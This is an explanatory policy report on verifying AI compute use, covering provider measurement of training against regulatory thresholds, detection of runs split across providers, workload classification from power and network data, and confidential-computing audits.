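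The provider can still measure power use and network traffic from outside. A chip draws considerably more power when working than when idle, but power use does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, so the provider has to calibrate its readings for each type of chip. Traffic between machines shows which of them are working together. Heim and colleagues suggest combining several measurements, since each alone gives limited insight, and they want providers to state in their terms of service what they collect and how they will use it. These readings reveal somewhat more about the customer than a bill does. For example, they can reveal utilisation, which indicates how good a developer's engineers are and would interest a rival.

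Measuring a customer's operations means the provider no longer has to guess utilisation, but it still doesn't know what the operations were for. An exact count for the whole account is only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, since the customer may have trained several models or served users as well. Even when all of the compute goes into developing one model, much of it goes on trial runs. Egan and Heim estimate that total usage is two to four times that of the final training run. If they are right, a customer that used exactly 10^26 operations to develop one model probably used between 2.5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 of them in the final run.

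A compute limit could apply to a customer's total usage or to a single training run. Total usage is easy to check, but this approach will also include developers whose individual models are under the limit. Applying the limit to a single run is closer to what regulators care about, but the provider then has to work out which operations were part of the same run.

### Capacity thresholds and usage thresholds

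The threshold of 10^26 operations is a usage threshold, which applies to a total that builds up over time. The 12 million TPP in the 2026 export rule is a capacity threshold, which limits how much computing power a customer has at any one moment. The two are easy to confuse because both are large numbers of something like operations.

An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which you get by rounding the chip's speed up to 1,000 trillion operations per second. Because TPP includes the bit length, it depends less on how the customer trains. With 8-bit numbers the H100 is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so its TPP stays the same.

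Together these chips have a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. At 34% utilisation, they would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, which is a fiftieth of the threshold in the 2023 executive order and a fifth of the EU's. A customer that stayed at the capacity threshold would need about 15 months to reach the EU's threshold and more than twelve years to reach the executive order's.

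A customer can exceed one of the two thresholds without reaching the other. A company that rents 38,000 H100s for one day has fifty times the capacity that the export rule allows without a licence, but it performs only about 10^24 operations, roughly 1% of the order's threshold. A company that kept 700 chips for fifteen years would cross the order's threshold while staying under the export rule's limit.

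Capacity is much easier to check than usage. The provider needs only the order, and can check it before supplying anything, without estimating utilisation or monitoring the customer afterwards. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether the rule adds their capacity together, but even that question is about how the sites are connected. A usage threshold follows the size of a model more closely, but the total becomes known only as the customer uses the machines, which is why Egan and Heim need their alerts at 50% and 80%.

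Executive Order 14110 had thresholds of both kinds. Its reporting threshold for clusters was about 101,000 H100s, but a cluster well under half that size can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Heim and colleagues therefore observed that the cluster reports would not cover every site where a developer could train a frontier model. A capacity threshold meant to cover them all would have to be based on a particular run length.

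### Splitting a run between providers

A developer might split a large run into parts that each stay under a threshold, as some people do with bank deposits. If it uses several accounts with one provider, that provider has all the information it needs to detect the split, as long as its identity checks link the accounts to the same owner. Heim and colleagues consider it relatively easy for a provider to detect a run spread over its own data centers. A run split between different providers is much harder to detect, and the split can happen in two ways.

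In a sequential split, the developer trains with one provider and then continues with another. If it uses 38,000 H100s for about three weeks at each of four providers in turn, each provider records about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold and too little to trigger even the 50% alert. But each provider can see that, at this rate, the customer would cross the threshold within 90 days. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track the rate of use as well as the total.

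A provider could, for example, ask for an explanation from any customer whose chips could reach the threshold within three months. This would also affect customers who briefly rent a large cluster for another purpose, and companies that serve a popular model to the public. Most of them would only have to make a declaration and perhaps talk to the provider, but enforcing the rule automatically would do much more damage.

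In a simultaneous split, the developer uses several providers at the same time. If ten providers supply 3,800 chips each for 90 days, each sees a tenth of the total compute and a tenth of the rate, and neither figure looks unusual. A lower capacity threshold would make this harder. If the threshold were 12 million TPP, a developer would need about 50 unconnected operators to complete the same run in 90 days without exceeding it at any of them. However, providers would then have to check every customer with more than 760 chips.

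Network traffic might reveal that a customer is splitting a training run across several providers at the same time. The parts of the run must exchange results, so data has to leave each provider's network. Providers meter incoming and outgoing data and sometimes charge for it, and Heim and colleagues suggest that its volume and timing can indicate whether outside machines are taking part. Training clusters normally exchange little data with outside machines, so heavy, regular traffic would be unusual. It would still be weak evidence, because customers move large datasets for many ordinary reasons, and a developer that finds a way to exchange results less often will send less data.

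### What sharing information would require

No provider can see what a customer rents elsewhere, so someone has to combine the providers' records. Heim and Egan propose that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold, and suggest using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two organisations find out which entries appear on both of their lists without revealing the others. In one common design, each provider scrambles its customers' identifiers with a secret key and sends them to the other provider, which scrambles them again with its own key. A customer on both lists ends up with the same scrambled identifier whichever key was applied first, while the remaining entries stay unreadable.

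This method works only if providers use the same identifier for the same customer. A tax number would be enough for a company that rents under its own name. If the developer has set up a separate company for each contract, the tax numbers won't match, and the providers would have to compare beneficial owners instead. The method therefore depends on accurate identity checks. Providers must also measure compute in the same way, because a total based on 34% utilisation cannot simply be added to one from hardware counters.

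Choosing which customers to put on the lists is difficult. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three providers, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If the lists include only customers who have passed the 50% alert, the developer appears on none of them. If the lists start at a lower level, any two providers that compare them will find a combined total of 8 × 10^25, which is still under the threshold. All three providers have to take part at once, and they have to add up quantities as well as match names, which a simple intersection doesn't do. More elaborate protocols can compute a sum privately, or the providers could trust an independent body to do it.

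To find a run divided between ten providers, the lists would have to include customers using as little as about a tenth of the threshold, or 3,800 H100s for 90 days. Egan and Heim expected in 2023 that most customers would be either far below the threshold or well above it, which would keep the lists short. That was plausible when a few developers dominated demand for large clusters, but it may no longer hold, given Epoch AI's finding that most AI compute probably goes to customers other than the frontier developers. A long list would include many companies that had done nothing except rent a lot of chips.

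A match would also prove very little by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic openly rent from several providers and would appear on every list, though the amounts they rent are secret. Even if a customer's combined total were large, someone would still have to establish whether it all went into one model. Resale makes the total harder to calculate. When Microsoft rents chips from a smaller cloud firm and supplies them to its own customer, both providers have records of the same hours, and the total will include those hours twice unless the rules specify which provider reports them.

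Providers are also competitors, and US antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another about their customers. Egan and Heim think this is manageable, citing a joint statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that well-designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But details of an attack are less commercially sensitive than how much a customer buys and from whom. So the agencies would probably have to issue guidance specifically on compute, as Egan and Heim recommend, or Congress would have to grant legal protection.

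Alternatively, each provider could report to the government, which would add up the figures. Heim and Egan suggest that providers could report every six months how much compute customers in each region had contracted for. These regional totals would not expose individual customers, but a surge in small rentals from one country might suggest that someone there was splitting up a large run to avoid detection. The later proposal for customer-by-customer totals would reveal split runs more directly and need no cryptography. However, it would create a government database of how much compute every large customer rents and from which providers. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would find that database valuable, and customers would have to trust the government to protect it.

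### Would evasion take more than ten providers?

Heim and colleagues argue that structuring might not be worth the effort. Performance improves slowly as compute grows, so a new generation of models generally needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is set slightly above the compute used for the largest existing models, the next generation will need about ten times the threshold. A developer would then have to divide the run between more than ten providers to keep every part under the threshold. Heim and colleagues think it would be very difficult to find that many providers with enough capacity, and even harder to use them all without being detected.

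The number of parts a developer would need to split a training run into depends on how far the run exceeds the threshold. At the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations, a run of 10^27 needs more than ten parts, but one of 1.5 × 10^26 needs only two. Not every new model has used ten times the compute of the last. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, now SpaceXAI, used about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, released in July 2025. A developer could have divided a run of that size among six providers.

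The largest developers could now use much more compute to train a model. If 60,000 H100s were about a tenth of SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025, the company had the equivalent of about 600,000. Using all of it for 90 days at 34% utilisation would produce about 1.6 × 10^27 operations. OpenAI, with the equivalent of more than 1.5 million H100s, could have reached about 4 × 10^27. These are upper limits, because both companies need much of their compute for other work. But someone trying to train a model of that size in secret would have to split the training among 16 to 40 providers to stay under a threshold still set at 10^26, so the argument is stronger for frontier models than it was in 2024.

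It is weaker for developers behind the frontier. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which would have been exceptional in 2024, needs only three providers. Training methods have improved, so the same number of operations now produces a more capable model. If regulators care only about the most powerful models, they can raise the threshold as the industry grows and leave these developers alone. If they worry about a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help build a biological weapon, a developer can reach it with fewer providers every year.

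The number of providers has probably grown as well. *Interconnected* named seven relevant cloud firms in 2023. Five companies still own most of the world's AI compute, and one of them, Meta, has built its data centers mainly for its own use. However, an evader only needs providers that can each host part of the run. A part that uses 10^26 operations takes 38,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 9,400 over a year, and fewer of a newer chip. Many more firms can supply 9,400 chips than a frontier cluster.

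The remaining obstacle is that splitting a training run between distant sites slows it down when the parts have to wait for one another. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines supplied by 30 contributors across three continents. The parts exchanged results only occasionally, which kept the delays small. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the executive order's threshold. It shows that a developer can coordinate many suppliers over ordinary connections, but it is weak evidence that anyone could train a frontier model this way.

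So ten is a reasonable rough figure for a developer that wants to match the frontier, but too high for one that would accept a smaller model. Each additional provider also checks the developer's identity itself. A developer that signs every contract in its own name will be found as soon as the providers or the government combine their records. To avoid that, it would need a separate company for each provider, each with different, believable owners.

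## Inferring from usage data what a customer is running

A provider can use the number of chips and hours to calculate the most training a customer could have done, but the same 60,000 chips might be serving a chatbot or simulating the weather. Workload classification means inferring the type of work from usage data. In small experiments, software classifies workloads very accurately when nobody is trying to fool it. Results are more mixed when the work is disguised, and there appear to be no tests on reinforcement learning or recommender systems, both of which matter for current rules.

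### Why training and serving look different

Heim and colleagues divide AI work into four stages: design, in which researchers try out ideas; training on a large dataset; enhancement, which includes fine-tuning a trained model on a smaller dataset; and deployment, or serving. Graphics and scientific computing sometimes use the same chips.

Large training runs stand out in usage data because their chips have to synchronize their work. Each chip processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then exchange results, so that every copy of the weights gets the same update, and start on the next batch. No chip can continue until the slowest has finished.

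A training run needs fast links between all of its chips, and data passes between them in a regular pattern. A company serving a popular model may use as many chips, but it divides them among many copies of the model, each running on a few chips that exchange data only with one another. The provider can therefore better distinguish training from serving by counting the chips that communicate with one another than by counting the chips the customer has rented.

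A training run also keeps its chips steadily busy day and night. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes thousands of chips working at or near their rated power for several days to several months. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), chips training a Llama language model on one machine averaged 93% load. When a model serves users, the load depends on their requests, which often come in bursts. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) describes chips swinging between idle and near-peak power as a result. Training also needs very little traffic with the outside world, whereas a public service constantly receives requests and sends answers.

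Training produces a regular cycle in power draw, because chips use a lot of power while calculating and less while exchanging results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put this cycle at about one second and cite published measurements in which power falls by about 30% during the exchange. All the chips do this at once, so the cycle shows up in the power supply of the whole building. Serving has no such shared cycle, because the software adds and removes requests at every step. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports an earlier study of cloud data centers, which found that an operator could safely attach only about 3% more training machines to the same supply, because they peak together, compared with about 21% more serving machines.

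Even a single chip uses power differently when it trains a model than when it answers users. Both tasks pass text forwards through the model, but training also works backwards through it to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text. Each training step ends with an update to the weights, during which power draw dips briefly because the speed of the chip's memory limits the update.

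Fine-tuning has the same cycle as training, so a provider would mostly recognise it by its smaller scale. The design stage should look like many short runs on few chips. Cryptocurrency mining keeps chips busy but needs almost no traffic between them. Scientific simulations are harder to distinguish from training because many also alternate between calculating and exchanging results.

### The process Heim and colleagues propose

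Heim and colleagues describe a four-step classification process. First, the provider lists which of its hardware configurations a customer could use to train a frontier model at reasonable cost and speed. They expect a short list, because providers tend to specialise. This step alone rules out the vast majority of customers.

The provider then collects labelled data for every configuration on the list, meaning usage data from workloads whose type it already knows. It can run or simulate these workloads itself, and providers with similar hardware could pool their data. This is probably the hardest step, because few providers have ever hosted a frontier training run and nobody will spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one just to get labelled data. Providers would have to extrapolate from smaller runs or use customers' declarations as labels, but false declarations would train the software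 on wrong labels.

In the third step, the provider decides how to tell types of work apart and tests its method on the labelled data. It could write simple rules, such as "more than 20,000 chips exchanging data in a steady rhythm for a week", or train a machine-learning classifier. Either way, somebody has to choose how sensitive to make the test. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that a regulator looking for secret training would want to catch every run, even if that meant more false alarms, whereas a provider would want to avoid accusing its customers. If a law left this choice to providers, they would probably choose a lenient test.

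Finally, the provider applies the test to customers who use or request the listed hardware. It checks their identity, asks them to declare what they will run, and compares each declaration with the classifier's result. If the two conflict, or the classifier's confidence is low, the provider investigates further. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they already often analyse this kind of data to understand and optimise customers' workloads.

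The developer in the earlier example declares several small training runs but is carrying out one large one. A classifier that only separates training from serving would not detect this, because both the declared and the actual workloads are training. To detect the false declaration, the provider has to find out how many chips are training the same model. Most published experiments test whether training can be distinguished from other work, which is easier to study on a few chips.

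### Accuracy when nobody is hiding anything

In 2024 the best evidence came from academic computing centers. Heim and colleagues cite the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains technical data on more than 3,000 workloads that ran on AI chips. Classifiers trained on this data reached 95% accuracy in telling AI workloads apart across ten model architectures. Researchers got similar accuracy on other kinds of high-performance computing, in some cases using power draw alone. Usage data therefore carries a lot of information about the software, but recognising a model's architecture is a different task from telling whether the customer is training or serving it.

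The paper acknowledges that the researchers ran most of the workloads themselves, so the software and datasets were more uniform than those of a real provider's customers would be. The researchers also used few hardware configurations. The paper adds that even a 5% error rate may be too high if the provider reports the result to a regulator.

For their study, Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centers. The runs included training and serving AI models, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and scientific computing. Once a second they recorded nine standard readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, which Nvidia chips provide without slowing the work down. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly labelled 3.1% of other work as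 training.

When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate, although it had often seen the same programs running on the other chips. Accuracy was much lower when they trained it on only one chip model, especially a consumer chip, so a provider would want training data from a range of hardware.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured power from outside the chip instead. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. The weight update at the end of each step made training particularly easy to recognise.

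Both studies share the first weakness that Heim and colleagues identified, since the researchers chose and ran the workloads. Both are also tiny compared with a frontier run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Larger runs may be easier to recognise. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw of a single saturated chip by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to exchange results with. The 30% drops occur when many chips pause together. But people outside the large companies can't easily confirm this, because most measurements from whole facilities are proprietary.

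### How many innocent customers would be flagged

A classifier that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if the workloads it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider hosts 1,000 large workloads and the law requires developers to report 20 of them. A classifier with 95% sensitivity flags 95% of the reportable workloads, or 19 of the 20. If it also has 95% specificity, it wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49, so more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

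| Illustrative case: 1,000 large workloads, 20 reportable | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity and specificity | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| The error rates of Rahman and Tajdari | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 95% rates, after order records rule out 800 workloads | 19 | 9 | 68% |
| 95% rates, followed by an inquiry into every flag | 18 | 5 | 78% |

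Checking order records first cuts false alarms more than improving the classifier does, and it takes almost no effort. The third row assumes that the provider uses these records to rule out 800 workloads that had too few chips or hours to reach the threshold.

The last row assumes that the provider looks into all 68 flags before telling anyone else. The provider clears 44 of the 49 innocent customers and, wrongly, one of the 19 guilty ones, so only 23 cases go to the regulator, 18 of them real. The inquiry has to use different evidence from the classifier's. Running the classifier again will mostly repeat its mistakes, because whatever makes an innocent workload resemble training will still be there. A company flagged for training that is really processing millions of documents overnight could instead show the provider its contracts for that work. Because 49 of the 68 customers under inquiry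 have done nothing wrong, most of the confidential information disclosed will come from innocent customers.

A much smaller share of flags would be correct if the classifier were used to check customers' declarations. Suppose that 18 of the 20 reportable developers declare their runs honestly. The provider then needs the classifier only to find the other two, among 982 workloads whose owners say they have nothing to report. At the same error rates, it would flag both of them along with 49 innocent customers, so only about one flag in 25 would expose a false declaration. The two developers would also have a reason to disguise their work, which makes the 95% sensitivity optimistic.

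Published error rates also cannot be used directly in a calculation like this one, because they usually apply to short periods. Rahman and Tajdari's figures are for 30-second windows. Kimpson and colleagues set a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute window. A day has 288 such windows, so an innocent facility would set off about three alarms daily. They therefore added up the evidence over many windows and raised an alarm only when the total was very unlikely to be due to chance. In simulations of 2,000 innocent facilities, three set off this stricter alarm during a day. At that rate, one or two of the 980 innocent workloads in the example would be flagged, but only if real facilities behave like the simulated ones.

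### Disguised work

A developer can change how it trains to make the usage data look more like something else. Rahman and Tajdari have begun to test such disguises systematically. Over five rounds, they invented disguises to beat the current classifier and then retrained the classifier on them, trying 20 families of disguise in total.

A classifier trained only on honest work did badly and missed every example of some disguises. After retraining on a disguise, it caught all further examples of that disguise. The fairest test uses disguises the classifier has never seen, because a real evader would invent its own. In that test, the classifier caught 95% on average when the evader did not know how it worked, and between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied the previous version. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several chips together, which are the most relevant for large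 models.

These results suggest that providers should keep their thresholds secret and update them often, even if their terms of service state what data they collect. A wrongly flagged customer would then find it hard to challenge the result.

Disguising a training run makes it less efficient, but estimates of how much differ. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises that slowed training by 28% to 69%, so the same run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the only disguises that hid a large share of windows did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same computation, so the developer needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. That estimate comes from training a model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a skilled team might find a disguise that requires less extra compute.

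Heim and Egan estimate that doubling the compute for a run of 10^26 operations would add at least $350 million to its cost. That would deter a company that is hiding a run just to avoid paperwork, but it might not deter a government-backed developer. A developer that hides its activity also has to rent more chips or keep them for longer. This extra compute appears on the provider's bill, which makes the developer more likely to be among the customers the provider examines.

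Monitoring for longer helps against most disguises. Kimpson and colleagues simulated their two most effective ones over a full day. The power-meter test detected every run using the first within six hours, and 87% of runs using the second within 24 hours. Longer monitoring would not have helped with nearly all of the remaining runs. The method also assumes that training keeps its regular cycle, so it does not cover training in which the chips no longer wait for one another. A large battery could also smooth out the power draw before it reaches the meter, and some data centers may install such batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid.

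A customer that rents bare-metal machines could send the provider false readings from the chips. External probes and power meters avoid this problem, but researchers have used similar measurements to recover model designs and users' text.

### Reinforcement learning

Many current models go through a further stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code. Software scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is the same kind of computation as answering users, and it takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

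This undermines the distinction between training and serving that the classifiers rely on. Suppose a run spends 80% of its computation generating attempts and 20% updating weights. A classifier that looks at short windows might correctly label four-fifths of them as resembling serving, and a provider that went by the majority would conclude that the customer was serving a model. If the provider counted only the windows that looked like training, it would record a run of 2 × 10^26 operations as 4 × 10^25, well under a threshold of 10^26. These percentages are illustrative, but the error would grow with generation's share of the run. The law has to specify whether generation counts towards the threshold, because more accurate measurement can't settle that question.

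A developer can also run the two halves of the work in different places. In the project described in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), separate machines around the world generated the attempts used to train a reasoning model. A provider that hosted only such machines would see what looks like a serving deployment. It might notice that the requests came from one source instead of many users, and that new copies of the model kept arriving. A single source of requests is weak evidence, since companies often run bulk jobs for themselves, such as testing a model or labelling data. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk serving may also have a regular cycle and set off a test designed to detect training.

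Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp describe any reinforcement learning among their runs. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged classification likely to be feasible for large-scale pre-training and serving. That judgement still looks reasonable, but those two categories cover less of what frontier developers do than they used to.

Some customers run training and serving on the same pool of chips simply to save money, which makes the two harder to tell apart. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data center that does this, giving users' requests priority and running training on whatever capacity is left. Such training would speed up at night and slow down during the day, so a provider could not identify it by looking for steady usage.

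### Recommender systems as a test case

The November 2026 export rule exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems. Could a data center tell from usage data whether the Chinese retailer in the earlier example was using its 2,000 chips only for this purpose?

A compute provider would learn very little about what a customer is running from whether the chips are training or serving, because a recommender needs both. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney explain that companies train these systems on people's purchases, searches and demographics, so a retailer has good reason to retrain its system regularly, perhaps every night when few people are shopping. Synchronised training at 3 a.m. could therefore be an exempt update to the recommender or the training of a language model that needs a licence.

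Other signals could help distinguish a recommender from a language model. Recommenders have traditionally stored huge tables describing users and products, and they spend much of their time reading from memory, whereas training a language model involves far more arithmetic for each item read. The data center could compare memory activity with power draw and look for a sudden change. It could also measure the size of the outputs leaving the data center, since a ranked list of products is much smaller than a page of text or a video. The Supercloud results give some reason to think this could work, because they involved telling architectures apart. But Rahman and Tajdari's study does not mention any recommender workloads, and some newer recommenders use the same basic design as language models, which would make the difference smaller.

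The word "exclusively" makes the task much harder. A safety regulator could ignore a small amount of unexplained training, because it is too little to build a frontier model. Under this exemption, the retailer would need a licence if it used 200 of the chips for something else on a single night. A classifier sensitive enough to detect such small departures will also flag many harmless ones. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at the 3.1% error rate that Rahman and Tajdari found, each chip would produce nearly 90 false alarms a day even if the retailer never trained anything.

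A system can also stop meeting the definition with almost no change in its usage data. If the retailer's software uses a small language model to write "because you bought hiking boots" under each suggestion, it no longer qualifies, because it generates new text. The chips would do slightly more work and the answers would be slightly longer, but a new page layout could have the same effect on traffic.

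So far, lawyers seem to expect data centers to rely on paperwork. Katten recommends that operators write rights to audit, suspend and terminate into their contracts, and get customers to state what they will use the chips for, including any model training. To use the exemption, the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier has made. The firm also advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available, because the rule's preamble seems to contradict it, saying that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

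Usage data could still support that paperwork. The data center's operator can check how many chips the retailer uses, whether they are linked, and whether the pattern of use has changed since the declaration. A change would give the operator a reason to ask questions. But the operator may hesitate to look, because an alarm it failed to follow up could later count as evidence that it knew of a prohibited use. And if the retailer answers that it has only improved its recommender, the operator can't verify this from power and traffic readings and would need evidence about the software itself.

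## Proving facts about a workload without revealing code or data

Many possible safety rules are hard to check from usage data. A regulator may want to know whether a developer trained on a banned dataset, whether it ran a required safety test, or whether the model it serves is the one that passed. Two models of the same design, trained on different text, use much the same power and produce much the same network traffic. Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting requirement for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and a provider could not have identified those models from their power use.

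Heim and colleagues call this kind of check detailed workload verification. They reject the simplest version, in which the provider opens the customer's files, because providers promise not to do that. Testing the finished model from outside is not enough either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that such tests miss models a developer uses only internally, and show how a model behaves but not how the developer trained it. The developer therefore has to supply evidence that an outsider can trust without reading the code or data.

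### How confidential computing works

Whoever operates a computer can normally read its memory, so a provider could in principle copy a customer's model weights or its users' messages while the chips process them. Confidential computing prevents this by running the work in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware whose contents the operator cannot read.

The first step is to encrypt the memory. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor encrypts data before storing it and decrypts it only when a calculation needs it. The machine's operator does not have the keys. Intel and AMD processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way, and Nvidia's recent AI chips extend the protection to their own memory and the links between chips.

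An outsider also needs to know which program is handling the secrets. When the environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, called the software's measurement. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one character of the file changes.

The outsider then sends the machine a fresh random number, and the hardware returns that number and the measurement in a signed statement called an attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks: the signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the measurement must match software the outsider already trusts, and the random number must be the one just sent, which rules out an old statement.

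The owner sends the secrets only after these checks, encrypted so that only that environment can read them. The program inside then processes them and outputs whatever its developers designed it to, which can be as little as the word "passed".

### A safety test in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Suppose a law allows a developer to release a model only if it gives toxic answers to fewer than 3% of an auditor's test prompts. The auditor wants to keep the prompts secret so that the developer can't train the model to pass, and the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for this situation and designed to run on rented machines that neither side trusts.

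The auditor and the regulator first agree on a test. A protected environment then starts up with open-source software, which anyone can inspect and rebuild to compute its expected measurement. The environment creates an encryption key pair and attests to the public key. The developer encrypts its weights with that key and sends them in, and the auditor does the same with the test. The software hashes both, runs the test in a sealed compartment, and releases a single score. The hardware signs a statement linking the model's hash, the test's hash and the score, and the statement goes into a public log.

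| Party | What it learns | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The score, but not the prompts | The hardware maker, and that the test cannot leak its weights |
| Auditor | The score and the model's hash, but not the weights | The hardware maker, and that the model cannot leak its prompts |
| Regulator | The test and the log entry | The hardware maker and its own judgement of the test |
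| Compute provider | The hours of machine time and the log entry | The hardware maker, if it acts on the result |

The developer cannot read the test code, which could have been written to steal the model's weights. Releasing only a single number, the score, limits this risk because a malicious test could hide only a few digits of information in it, far too little to copy a model with billions of weights.

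The log entry also helps users check which model the developer serves. The developer can serve its model from another protected environment, whose software hashes the weights as they load and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. Users then receive a signed statement with each answer, linking it to the tested model and its score. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so even a small update needs a new test, which would burden developers that update their models every few weeks.

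Schnabl and colleagues make one exception, which lets a developer test a compressed copy of its model and serve the original, provided an attestation shows that the copy came from the original. In their prototype, a compressed Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters answered 51.4% of the questions on a standard knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version. Other settings caused some of the gap, but a regulator would be wise to insist on testing the version that people will use.

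Everyone listed in the table has to trust the hardware maker. The developer and auditor could repeat the test on hardware from several makers, so each outsider can choose which attestation to believe. But every extra machine receives the secrets, and a flaw in any machine could expose the weights.

### What the protection costs

The 2025 prototype was slow because it used a protected environment from Amazon that ran on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected AI chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on ordinary processors without protection, and $0.12 on the AI chip. Protection roughly doubled the cost, but most of the 48-fold difference between the protected environment and the AI chip came from using ordinary processors.

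AI chips with built-in protection have nearly closed that gap for serving models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with the protection on and off on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The protection reduced serving speed by about 1–3% when the software was configured well, including for a model with 229 billion parameters, and by 30–40% when it was configured badly. It reduced training speed by 10–13% for models of about 40 billion parameters.

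Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so independent replication would be useful. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), a separate benchmark on an older chip, also found a fairly stable throughput gap between protected and unprotected serving. Neither result shows whether the protection holds against an attacker.

The training figure matters most for rules about data. A developer could prove that it did not use a banned dataset by training with a program that compares every document with a list of banned ones and attests to the hash of the finished weights. But the whole run would have to be protected, for months and on tens of thousands of chips. Asad and Grunseid found that the chips calculate at full speed and that the delay comes from encrypting the data they send to one another. They did not measure traffic between machines,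 which a frontier run depends on, so the slowdown in such a run could well exceed 13%. Even a 10–13% slowdown would add $35 million to $45 million to the cost of a $350 million run.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) says that memory limits and slowdowns make it impractical to run whole fine-tuning or serving pipelines for large models in protected environments. That looks out of date for serving on current chips, but it may still be right for frontier training, since none of these measurements covers more than eight chips.

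### From pilots to production

Organisations have begun to use the method on confidential material. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot that the non-profit ran on Nvidia H100s with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, a publicly available model, and questions from a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later reported a test in which both sides had confidential material. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on such evaluations.

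Ordinary customers cannot yet get this assurance from the biggest services. Google and Amazon rent out protected environments, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither offers them through its main service for ready-made models (Vertex AI and Bedrock, respectively). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies attestation of AI workloads as still needing research and development before regulators could rely on it. That seems fair for training, but attesting a one-off safety test is a much smaller job and much closer to being ready.

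### Re-running part of the training

A developer can also show how it trained a model by letting a verifier repeat some of the training. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the developer used it, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals (checkpoints). Yonadav Shavit proposed a system based on this approach in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested ways of checking transcripts in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023).

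The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for the next segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two never match exactly, because small rounding differences between chips build up. The verifier therefore calculates a relative error:

**error = distance between the repeated and reported weights ÷ average distance the two runs moved the weights during the segment**

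If the error is larger than rounding can explain, the developer did something in that segment that it did not declare.

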